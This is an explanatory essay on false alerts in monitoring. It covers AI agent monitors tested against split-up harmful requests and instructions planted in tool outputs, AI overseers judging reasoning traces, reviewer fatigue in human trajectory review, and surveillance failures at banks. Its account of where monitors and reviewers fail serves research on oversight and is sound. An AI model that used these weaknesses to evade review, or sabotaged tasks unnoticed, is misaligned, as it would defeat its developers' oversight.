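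The 63% comes from their benchmark. One of their monitors reads the whole conversation and rates how malicious the tasks in it are. Running on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, it caught 96% of the runs in which users split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, while flagging less than 10% of harmless runs, the limit Pramod and colleagues had set. On attacks that used instructions planted in emails and other tool outputs, the same monitor could not get its false alarm rate below 63%. A second monitor, which estimated the probability that the user's messages and the tool outputs had a harmful goal, could not get below 86%.

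The floor was so high partly because every harmless run in that test also contained a planted instruction, which the agent refused to follow. A monitor that looks for malicious text detects it whether or not the agent obeys. Most harmless runs in ordinary use contain no attack, so a developer who deployed the same monitor would probably see a much lower floor. The monitor would still be poor at telling successful attacks from failed ones.

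Changing the question helped more than using a bigger model. When Pramod and colleagues asked the monitor to rate the agent's latest action instead, with the conversation as context, it caught 99.7% of the planted-instruction attacks within the 10% limit. They also tried the original question on Qwen models with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. At every size, the monitor scored a harmful run higher than a harmless one only 58% to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

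A monitor's design can also set a floor on false alerts. Pramod and colleagues built a monitor in which one role read the untrusted material and summarized it for a second role, which gave the verdict. On the split-up requests, about a quarter of harmless runs got the maximum score. They traced most of these scores to the summary, which biased the second role toward a harmful verdict. In cases like these, the developer could have people review a random sample of the runs tied at the top, but this would miss the same proportion of real attacks as it removed of false alerts.

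Even monitors that judged actions had trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues took runs with split-up requests and rewrote them so that the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful action. With most of the models they tried, the monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs. Pramod and colleagues count these alerts as false because the agent did no harm. A developer looking for malicious users might still want them, much as a bank may want to know about a bullying trader even when it has nothing to report to the FCA.

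Even the monitor that caught 99.7% of attacks would produce mostly false alerts in ordinary use. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack and the developer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 10% of harmless runs. Out of a million runs, the monitor would produce 997 real alerts and 99,900 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be false, about the same share as at the banks. A stricter threshold would reduce that share, but the monitor would miss more attacks.

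### The price of the last few errors

Developers can also try to improve a monitor by giving it more to read. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of this on AI overseers, models that accept or reject another model's work. In one of its 19 tasks, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and reasonable prices. An assistant recommends a restaurant that either meets all the criteria or fails exactly one. The overseer sees the recommendation and a set of customer reviews. When the restaurant fails a criterion, the set always includes the review that shows it.

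Chen and colleagues then varied the trace, the assistant's account of how it reached its answer. Every overseer judged every task at four levels of detail: no trace, a short summary, a detailed walk-through with a claim that every criterion had been checked, and a longer version with an added claim that one criterion had been double-checked. These traces came from a template rather than real work, unlike an agent's trajectory, which contains its actual tool calls. The worry was that an impressive account would make overseers gullible.

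Seeing a detailed trace made the overseers more suspicious. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, going from no trace to a detailed one cut missed errors from 1.4% to 0%, but raised false alarms, meaning rejections of correct recommendations, from 39% to 60%. Chen and colleagues distinguish between how well an overseer can tell good work from bad and how much doubt it needs before it rejects something. The detailed trace hardly changed the first but lowered the second. Lowering a monitor's threshold would produce much the same pattern.

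The effect varied greatly between models. With the most elaborate trace, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% for a Qwen model, and by about 20 percentage points each for models from Google and MiniMax. For two Claude Opus models they rose by roughly 10 points, which could have been chance. Overseers had often rejected a recommendation because they couldn't match the evidence to it, so naming the restaurant in each review removed many of the false alarms. Even with the names, more elaborate traces led the Qwen, Google and MiniMax models to reject more correct work.

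Some of the models were also hard to validate. The Qwen model reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so a developer couldn't use its reported confidence to filter out mistakes. The MiniMax model changed its decision in about 17% of cases when Chen and colleagues repeated the same question, compared with about 1% for the Claude models.

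Whether the detailed trace is worth having depends on the cost of a missed error relative to a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculate that it pays only if a missed error costs at least 15 times as much. But half the recommendations in their experiment were wrong. If only one in 1,000 were, there would be far fewer errors to catch and about twice as many correct recommendations to reject by mistake. For a million recommendations, the two cases look like this:

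| | Half are wrong | One in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors caught | 7,000 | 14 |
| Extra false alarms | 105,000 | 209,790 |
| Extra false alarms per extra error caught | 15 | about 15,000 |

The break-even ratio rises from 15 to about 15,000, although the overseers are no worse than before. If each false alarm took a person ten minutes to clear, catching one more error would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. That might be worth doing to stop an agent from stealing a company's data, but not to stop it from choosing a bad restaurant.

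The ratio of 15,000 is rough, because each level of trace in that condition involved only 285 judgments of wrong recommendations, and the 1.4% miss rate amounts to four misses. With eight misses, the ratio would have been about 7,500. The errors were also easy to find, because the evidence against them was always on the screen. A developer's agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a detailed trace would help an overseer find those mistakes or hide them.

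## How reviewers respond to long runs of false alerts

A reviewer might close the one alert that mattered because they were tired after several hours of reading, had seen so many harmless alerts that they assumed this one was harmless too, had stopped trusting the monitor, or had four minutes for a case that needed ten. People tend to call all of this alert fatigue, but a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. A break might help a tired reviewer, but it would make things worse for one who is short of time, because alerts keep arriving during the break.

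The most useful experiments come from other jobs where people look for something rare or work with unreliable alarms, such as airport baggage screening, breast-cancer screening and family medicine. Applying their findings to compliance staff, or to people who read agent trajectories, takes some guesswork.

### Attention over a long session

In 1948 Mackworth published an experiment in which Royal Air Force radar operators watched a hand move around a clock face and reported its occasional jumps. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports that the operators became more likely to miss a jump after about 10 to 15 minutes. Their performance kept getting worse during the first half-hour and then levelled off. Short breaks restored it.

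Each jump was over in a moment, so an operator who looked away missed it for good. Speed and colleagues doubt that a task with such brief signals is the right model for baggage screening, where the screener can stop the belt and look at a bag for longer. They cite a meta-analysis of 42 experiments on sustained attention in which no signal lasted more than 1.5 seconds. A suspicious chat stays on the screen until the reviewer closes the alert, so someone whose mind wanders can reread it.

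When people inspect things at their own pace, their performance doesn't always decline over time. In one study that Speed and colleagues cite, inspectors spent four hours looking for flaws with electric currents and detected them equally well throughout. In another, people searching for weeds from the air got significantly worse over several hours.

European rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the limit probably came from research like Mackworth's, since it didn't come from tests of baggage screening. In an earlier simulation, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners looked at X-ray images for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Neither group's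 performance fell, but the screeners who took breaks felt less distress.

*Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) did find a decline in a longer test, in which certified screeners worked for four hours or 1,000 images. By the fourth hour, the screeners were detecting fewer threats but also raising fewer false alarms. They could still tell dangerous bags from harmless ones as well as in the first hour, but they wanted more evidence before calling a bag dangerous. The effect was similar to raising a monitor's alert threshold, which makes it flag fewer dangerous items and fewer harmless ones.

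If bank reviewers change in the same way, they would escalate fewer cases late in the day, both real and innocent. The specialists who receive the escalations would see fewer obvious mistakes and might conclude that the reviewers were doing better, even though they were missing more real cases.

### When almost everything is harmless

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

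Experts also miss more cases when cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe of people who read mammograms for a living. The readers missed 30% of the study's cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

Very rare targets may be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap could be because the rare ones were unfamiliar or hard to see. But real misconduct may have the same problem, since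 a reviewer who has seen hundreds of clumsy jokes about insider tips may never have seen a real tip.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people searching for targets that appeared about half the time with people whose targets appeared 1% to 30% of the time. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to say that no target was present, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from everything else hardly changed. Professionals and novices showed no reliable difference.

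The size of the effect is uncertain. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave out dull ones. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. The direction of the effect is much clearer, and they expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

It is partly rational for reviewers to want more evidence when real cases are rare, because most alerts are then false even if the monitor is accurate. If insider dealers are 50 times as likely as innocent traders to write a certain chat message, an alert on that message is 98% likely to be real when half of the reviewer's alerts are real, but only about 34% likely when one in 100 is. But missing a serious case usually does far more harm than escalating an innocent one, so a reviewer who tries to be right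 as often as possible will close too many alerts.

The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after every item whether they were right than in studies that gave no feedback, although the estimate is imprecise. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep hearing that they were right to say "nothing there" become more certain that targets are rare. Most bank reviewers presumably get much less feedback, and nobody tells them right after they close an alert whether they were correct, so the experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate what happens in a compliance team.

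People who get no feedback can even drift the other way and flag more as targets become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories with fuzzy boundaries. As one category became rarer, people without feedback began to include items they would once have left out. A bank reviewer who rarely sees insider dealing might likewise begin to escalate mild gossip about companies. This would waste an investigator's time, but the reviewer would miss less insider dealing. Caruso and colleagues note that this broadening of categories hasn't reliably appeared in visual searches, where withholding feedback has usually just weakened the low-prevalence effect.

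### When the alarm is usually wrong

Distrust of the monitor is, in principle, a different problem from the rarity of targets. A reviewer who knows that misconduct is rare could still take every alert seriously if the monitor were nearly always right. The two problems are hard to separate in a review queue, because the share of alerts that are real measures both how often the reviewer sees a target and how reliable the monitor is. Most laboratory searches for rare targets involve no alarm, so distrust can't explain their results.

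One theory, which psychologists call probability matching, is that people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be real. Suppose ten of 100 alerts are real, and a reviewer investigates ten of the 100. If the alerts gave no information about what set them off, the reviewer would have to choose at random and would catch one of the ten real alerts on average. A reviewer who can read the flagged chat should do better, but how much better depends on whether the reviewer still reads it properly.

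Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that probability matching may explain how clinicians respond to computer alerts. They studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. In that time, the clinicians' software showed them about 1.3 million reminders, such as for a vaccine that was due, and about 330,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

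Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate 30% lower for each extra reminder. By that estimate, a clinician who gets four reminders per visit accepts about 7% fewer in total than one who gets three, because four times 0.7 is 2.8, which is less than three. If the extra reminder caused the drop, sending it would be counterproductive. The study can't establish that, since it compared clinicians who happened to get different numbers of reminders. Those who got more may have had more complicated patients, though the researchers tried to adjust for this.

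About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for every five percentage points that this share rose. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats, and for drug warnings they dismissed 99.9%.

Some of this is surely good judgement. A doctor whose patient refused a vaccine in March has little reason to respond to the same reminder in April. Ancker and colleagues didn't review the alerts to see which ones clinicians should have accepted, so their study measures willingness to respond and provides little evidence about harmful mistakes. Similarly, a bank can't tell how tired its reviewers are from the share of alerts they close, because if 99% of the alerts are false, a perfect reviewer closes 99% of them.

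A drop in that share can also mislead. In one hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists paying more attention. Suppose they had accepted seven alerts in every 100, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode. They would still accept the same seven, now out of 50, and their override rate would be 86%. To show that they were paying more attention, the study would have to show that they accepted more of the important alerts than before.

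Some evidence does not fit the idea that people respond less when they get more alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review of drug-safety alerts that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. A later study of drug-interaction alerts also found no relationship.

It also isn't clear that people respond less to an alert just because they have seen it for months. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the day they went live. Only one showed the pattern that familiarity should produce, with clinicians responding most at the start and less later. That reminder was for flu vaccines, and the fall was probably seasonal, because patients who came in late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere. In another study, however, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from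 about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Studies of hospital alarms show some more direct signs of distrust. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. The alerts' effects were mostly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some studies linked frequent false alarms to staff ignoring alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse. In some cases staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

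People can distrust alerts without being tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study also from 2026, one participant explained that staff felt no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that they didn't rely on them. If a survey asked that participant about fatigue, the answer would be reassuring even though the alerts weren't helping staff.

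### When there isn't enough time

Airport screeners who have to work quickly also get worse as a session goes on. Buser and colleagues describe a study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016) that used data from a working airport. Airports superimpose pictures of weapons and other threats on images of real bags and record whether screeners notice. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, or less than about 11 seconds per image, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled. At slower rates, detection stayed steady throughout sessions of up to 30 minutes.

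Buser and colleagues found something similar over longer sessions. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport could screen for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The first group's detection rate held steady at low and average workloads. At high workloads it fell as the session went on, because the screeners sped up. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes.

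Those screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the people still working at 50 minutes were probably the ones who weren't tired. A bank that made everyone read alerts for an hour might get worse results. The screeners also saw a fake threat in about 2% of the images and learned immediately whether they had caught it. A reviewer who sees one reportable case a year has no such regular tests to help them stay alert.

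Ancker and colleagues, by contrast, found that clinicians with more patients and more visits a year were no less likely to accept alerts. But yearly totals are a poor measure of time pressure, because a full-time doctor with 2,000 visits may have more time for each patient than a part-time one with 800. The study had no data on how rushed clinicians were during a visit. In the hospital interviews, staff named time pressure as a cause of alert fatigue.

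Lack of time can cause mistakes even if the reviewer is rested, trusts the monitor and expects to find misconduct. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the reviewer has four minutes per alert, they can only escalate alerts without checking, close them without checking, or check a few properly and leave the rest.

### Breaks, feedback and fewer alerts

Breaks have the clearest benefit where attention has to be continuous. They restored performance in Mackworth's experiment. In the hour-long baggage simulation, they made no difference to accuracy but reduced distress, so an employer may still want them to make the job more bearable. In another one-hour test, described by Buser and colleagues, novices took ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes, five-minute breaks every 20 minutes, or breaks whenever they liked. The three groups performed equally well, so the exact schedule may not matter much,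 at least over an hour.

There is less evidence about rotating people between tasks. Airport screeners often rotate to another position after 20 minutes, but the airport studies didn't separate the effect of changing tasks from the effect of resting. Rotation also has a drawback for banks, because a reviewer who moves between Hindi chats and bond trades has to know a lot about both.

Several obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. People got better at finding rare targets only when the experimenters interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. These bursts also led to more false alarms.

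*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that would be easier to use at work. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. The experimenters then added 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told the students after each one whether they had found it. The students detected more of the Ts in the original displays without raising more false alarms. Scattering the extra displays through the session worked about as well as putting them in one block.

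In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, planted displays raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. But when Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye-tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often and didn't look at more of the display than before, which may explain the result. The benefit didn't require feedback and seems to have come from making the target feel common.

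This limits what planted alerts could do for a bank. In the first experiment, planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A bank with 2,600 alerts a day, 1% of them real, would have to plant about 830 fake cases a day to reach 25%, and pay people to read them. Planting fewer might help a little, and with even a handful the bank can measure whether reviewers notice them. But if the planted cases were all about insider dealing, reviewers might get no better at spotting collusion.

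Planted cases also need to work better than alternatives such as having two people screen each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over using two readers. Becker and colleagues report that one study found that a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another found that it didn't. For a bank, a second reader would double the cost of reviewing each alert.

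Employers could give misleading feedback instead. In some experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people found more rare targets after the experimenters falsely told them they had missed some. But in a simulated mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. A company that lied to its staff this way would also lose their trust once they found out.

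Fewer false alerts should help with several of these problems. Cutting the false-alert share from 99% to 95% without losing real alerts frees up time and makes real cases five times as common in the queue. It is hard to predict how this would affect reviewers' readiness to escalate. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in how common targets were. If this held at such low rates, going from 1% real alerts to 5% would undo only about 0.2 of the 1.8 standard deviations. However, most of the experiments they combined used rates of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. Players in the game did far better with items above 1% than with items below 0.15%, which suggests that small differences could matter a lot more at the lowest rates.

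Repeat alerts may be the easiest to remove. Ancker and colleagues recommend showing clinicians fewer repeat reminders for the same patient. A monitor that flags a trader every Friday for the same harmless phrase creates similar clutter. A bank that suppresses these alerts would still have to catch any later use of the phrase that means something else.

### Reading a trajectory

The people in these experiments were screeners, clinicians, radar operators, students and people playing a game. None was reviewing a bank's alerts or deciding whether an AI agent had done something wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies research on automation to people who oversee agents, and argues that this work wears down the attention and skill it requires. The paper presents no experiment of its own, but it cites early studies of programmers who supervise coding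 agents.

Mackworth's result probably transfers least, because someone reading a trajectory after the run can scroll back, search for a filename or put it aside for later. People who watch an agent live are closer to the radar operators, because the agent keeps producing new steps whether or not they are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues are mostly concerned with this live supervision, in which users who must approve one action after another stop looking closely at them.

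A long trajectory creates a different time-on-task problem, because reviewing a single one can take longer than a whole session of airport screening. A run with 20,000 words of messages and tool output takes 80 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The reviewer may also need to remember a password from message 12 to understand what the agent did with it at message 60, whereas the screeners didn't have to remember the first bag to judge the last.

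The low-prevalence effect seems more likely to carry over. It has appeared with letters, road hazards, baggage and mammograms, and it mainly changes how much evidence people want, which matters for text too. But a reviewer of trajectories has to find the step that might be harmful as well as judge whether it was. Finding the step resembles a visual search. Some researchers think that people give up a search sooner when targets are rare, and giving up sooner would be especially harmful with a trajectory. In the phishing run that Pramod and colleagues describe, a reviewer who gets bored and stops at message 10 sees nothing wrong. If the monitor points to the step that raised the alert, the reviewer can start there, but this helps only if it is the right step.

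The second job is closer to sorting items with fuzzy boundaries. Agents often do careless or odd things without malice, such as deleting a temporary file that nobody asked them to delete. Reviewers who rarely see real sabotage and get no feedback might start to count such actions as sabotage, as the sorting experiments suggest, or come to treat everything as carelessness, as the visual experiments suggest. A developer could find out which is happening by giving reviewers some of last month's trajectories again, without telling them, and comparing their new decisions with the old ones.

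Reviewers' distrust may depend on how much information an alert gives them. A suspicion score of 8 out of 10 on its own is rather like a siren, signaling danger without giving a reason. An alert that includes the command and the reason it looks dangerous gives the reviewer something to check, even if previous alerts were wrong. Repeated alerts are likely to be a problem in agent monitoring too, since an agent that retries a harmless command 30 times could set off 30 alerts. Grouping these by trajectory would leave the reviewer with a single alert.

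Shortage of time probably matters most, because reviewers have a lot to read and many ways to skip it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable when the agent is honest and competent, but they miss the cases that need review, such as a plan that leaves out a step.

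Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including enforced breaks, rotation, shifts for long tasks and regular practice at doing the work without AI. All are plausible, but the mixed results from airports are a reason to test them before relying on them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on more complicated runs. This takes no new technology, since the review software can record when somebody opens and closes a trajectory. If reviewers spend four minutes on both a 1,000-word run and a 20,000-word run, they can't be reading most of the longer one.

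## What regulators found when surveillance missed misconduct

In most of the surveillance failures that regulators have described in detail, nobody looked at the suspicious trades or payments because the data never reached the monitor, the monitor's rules were wrong, or the bank had capped the number of alerts. Even a rested, attentive reviewer would have had no alert to act on. Regulators have published much less about reviewers who saw a real alert and closed it, perhaps because that mistake is harder to find.

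### Data that never reached the monitor

The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes faults at several unnamed firms. One of them, Firm A, bought a surveillance system whose insider-dealing rule raised an alert only if there was both a significant price move and a news story. Nobody had activated the news feed, and the firm skipped the testing that would have revealed this, so the rule raised no alerts for over three years. Firm A learned of the problem only when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm hadn't reported.

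Nobody noticed that the rule had produced no alerts for three years, probably because insider dealing is rare and there were no false alerts to complain about.

Firm C's fault was harder to spot. The firm let some clients connect directly to a trading venue and believed that a daily feed sent their orders to its monitor, but the feed left those orders out for several years. The firm's other orders reached the monitor and raised alerts, which may have convinced staff that everything was working. The FCA reports that firms sometimes find such faults within weeks but in extreme cases have taken two years or more.

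JPMorgan had the same kind of problem on a much larger scale. In June 2021, while adding a new exchange to its systems, the bank discovered gaps in its surveillance of at least 30 trading venues, some dating back to at least 2014. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024), the bank had failed to monitor billions of order messages on one US exchange between 2014 and 2021, more than 99% of the total there. JPMorgan told the CFTC that most of these messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange.

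JPMorgan checked some of its data feeds for completeness every quarter. It exempted feeds directly from an exchange because it assumed an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. The exchange's data may have been accurate, but JPMorgan hadn't configured its systems to take in all of it.

With a gap this large, the monitor's quality hardly matters. If a monitor catches 90% of the spoofing in the orders it receives, but receives only 1% of an exchange's orders, it will catch about 0.9% of the spoofing on that exchange, assuming spoofing is equally common in the other orders. An AI developer that forgets to connect some of its agents to the monitor has the same problem, and can't detect it from the share of alerts that are false.

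JPMorgan's gaps were especially awkward because the bank had settled spoofing charges with the CFTC in September 2020. In that settlement, it described improvements to its surveillance, which it said covered more than 40 futures and options exchanges. JPMorgan says it didn't know about the gaps at the time. Johnson (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* that the improvements had failed.

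The CFTC set a penalty of $200 million but counted JPMorgan's payments to other regulators toward half of it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed $250 million, and the Federal Reserve imposed $98.2 million, so the bank owed about $448 million in all. The OCC (2024) also found that the bank lacked adequate data controls. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reports that the OCC ended its order in March 2026 without explaining why.

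The CFTC penalised the bank for failing to monitor the orders, without finding that anyone had used them to manipulate the market. It also ordered the bank to report any misconduct that a later review found.

### Rules that could not raise the alert

A monitor can also receive all the right data and apply the wrong rule to it. Firm B, another of the FCA's examples, built its own model to detect insider dealing in corporate bonds. The model was supposed to raise an alert when a bond's price moved sharply soon after somebody traded it. Because of a coding mistake, it raised one only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved.

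This made no difference for popular bonds, which the firm traded every day. But if a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday, its price jumped on Wednesday, and the firm didn't trade it that day, the model generated no alert. Inside information can be particularly valuable in such bonds, which made the gap more serious.

The mistake went unnoticed for years because the model still produced a reasonable number of alerts, and some led to STORs. Compliance found the fault only after someone in the front office reported a suspicious trade and the team discovered that the model had raised no alert for it. Firm B could have had a lower share of false alerts than most of its competitors and still have missed many of the cases it built the model to find.

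Sometimes a surveillance rule works as the firm intended, but the firm has set it to check too little. The FCA found a small number of firms that checked for insider dealing only in the 24 hours before an announcement. People may know about a merger for weeks before it becomes public, so these checks would miss anyone who bought two days before the announcement. Some firms also failed to monitor cancelled and amended orders, which left them with little chance of detecting spoofing.

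Citigroup's London broker-dealer lacked many of the surveillance rules it needed. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), the firm did not identify significant gaps in its trade surveillance until January 2018, 18 months after the Market Abuse Regulation took effect. The FCA fined it £12,553,800, after a 30% discount for settling.

The delay had little to do with the staff who reviewed alerts. By June 2016, surveillance staff had made a spreadsheet that compared types of market abuse with the products Citigroup traded, and coloured each combination red, amber or green. Compliance specialists who knew the products refused to approve it. A week later, the same specialists marked as complete the firm's objective of implementing the new law. One of the people responsible for it thought it included surveillance, and another thought it didn't. In October 2016 the board heard that implementation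 was complete.

A year later, the spreadsheet listed more than 900 gaps but didn't show which ones mattered. Staff cut the number to about 220 by asking whether each kind of abuse could occur with each product. They ranked the risks by likelihood and impact, and kept revising the analysis. The version they completed in January 2018 covered 23 types of behaviour and 39 products, with the following results.

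| Risk tier | Risks | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most serious) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 74 | 28 | 11 | 35 |
| 3 | 148 | 49 | 12 | 87 |
| 4 | 298 | 38 | 17 | 243 |
| Tail risks | 77 | 32 | 15 | 30 |

Citigroup had covered all of the most serious risks but left almost half of the second-tier risks uncovered. The gaps also varied by market. In shares, which made up 73% of daily trading volume, the firm covered about half of its third-tier risks. In commodities, which made up less than 1% of volume, it covered none of the 20 third-tier risks. A manager could have seen a steady flow of alerts about shares without learning anything about commodities.

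Citigroup budgeted $230,000 for the work in 2016 and $600,000 in 2017, but spent neither amount because the analysis wasn't finished. It set aside $1 million for 2018 and spent about $14.5 million, plus nearly 182,000 staff hours, about what 100 people work in a year. By the end of 2018, it had closed every second-tier gap and more than half of the third-tier gaps. It decided its existing policies, training and other controls were enough for the fourth tier.

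The FCA still finds incomplete data feeds, badly calibrated alerts and weak testing at some firms, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *FCA outlines focus areas for buy-side and sell-side firms*.

### U.S. Bank's cap on alerts

The best-documented case of a bank capping its alerts concerns money laundering. American banks must monitor payments for signs that someone is hiding the proceeds of crime, and must send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. These reports are roughly equivalent to STORs. Money-laundering monitors look for different things, so their error rates are a poor guide to those in trade surveillance, but the review queue works in much the same way.

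From at least 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank limited its alerts to a number its small investigation team could handle, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes limits on two tools. One scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer, totaled the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. On the software vendor's advice, the bank set a fixed number of alerts per month instead of a score above which every account would raise one. The number fell from a high of 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The other tool applied 22 rules to the same transactions, and the bank capped the six that typically raised the most alerts.

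Under such a cap, an account's chance of raising an alert depends on what other customers are doing. An account that ranks 450th in a quiet month makes the top 500, but with the same score it might rank 700th in a busy month, and nobody would look at it.

For much of this time U.S. Bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets, it had 30 according to FinCEN and 32 according to the complaint. The bank paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired some away. One employee's notes said the number of alerts investigators worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and called this a risk. In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme told the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and would soon have to work more alerts.

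The bank had good evidence that the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity. From 2007 it used below-threshold sampling, in which investigators reviewed some of the items that fell just short of raising an alert. In November 2011 staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious activity report. The complaint gives a range of averages, from 30% to 80%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that investigators would see more of these cases. Instead, the bank stopped the sampling in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped because the results showed it was failing to deal with the problem.

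A rate of 50% is very high for items that the bank had decided not to investigate. In trade surveillance, well over 90% of the alerts that reach reviewers are usually false. The samples came from just below the limits, so the rate would have been lower further down the ranking, but U.S. Bank's caps were plainly excluding more than false alarms.

A consultant later estimated that U.S. Bank would have filed another 561 reports if it had kept its scoring tool's limit at 1,000 alerts a month between April 2006 and December 2008, instead of cutting it to 500. Investigators would have had to review up to 16,500 more alerts over those 33 months, or about 29 for each extra report. If an investigator could clear ten a day, two or three more people could have handled the extra alerts.

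Managers also hid the caps. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps and told them that regulators already knew. In 2013 staff prepared a presentation warning the chief executive about the caps, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to them. A memo from the same year described the programme as an attempt to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

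The bank began to fix its monitoring in June 2014, after questions from the OCC. It later reviewed old transactions and filed 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million of suspicious activity. FinCEN attributes these late reports to suppressed alerts. Of these, 987 came from several six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014. The other 541 came from a separate review of the bank's rules covering September 2015 to February 2016, after the bank had begun lifting its caps. Since the bank rechecked only part of the period when the caps were in force, it probably missed many more. Because the reports record only suspicions, nobody can say how many involved actual crimes.

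### The 90-day rule and other gaps

U.S. Bank also suppressed repeat alerts. After an account triggered an alert, the 22 rules could not raise another on it for 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report. A limited review of three of the rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts in 2013, meaning alerts for which the reviewer couldn't find a reasonable explanation. The complaint puts the number at up to 6,000.

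U.S. Bank wrongly assumed that a second alert about an account contained no new information. An AI developer could make the same mistake by muting an agent for a day after a reviewer clears its first alert. Doctors' experience with repeated reminders gives some support for showing reviewers fewer repeats. The developer could do that and still monitor the agent by grouping later alerts with the first and reopening the case if the agent does something different.

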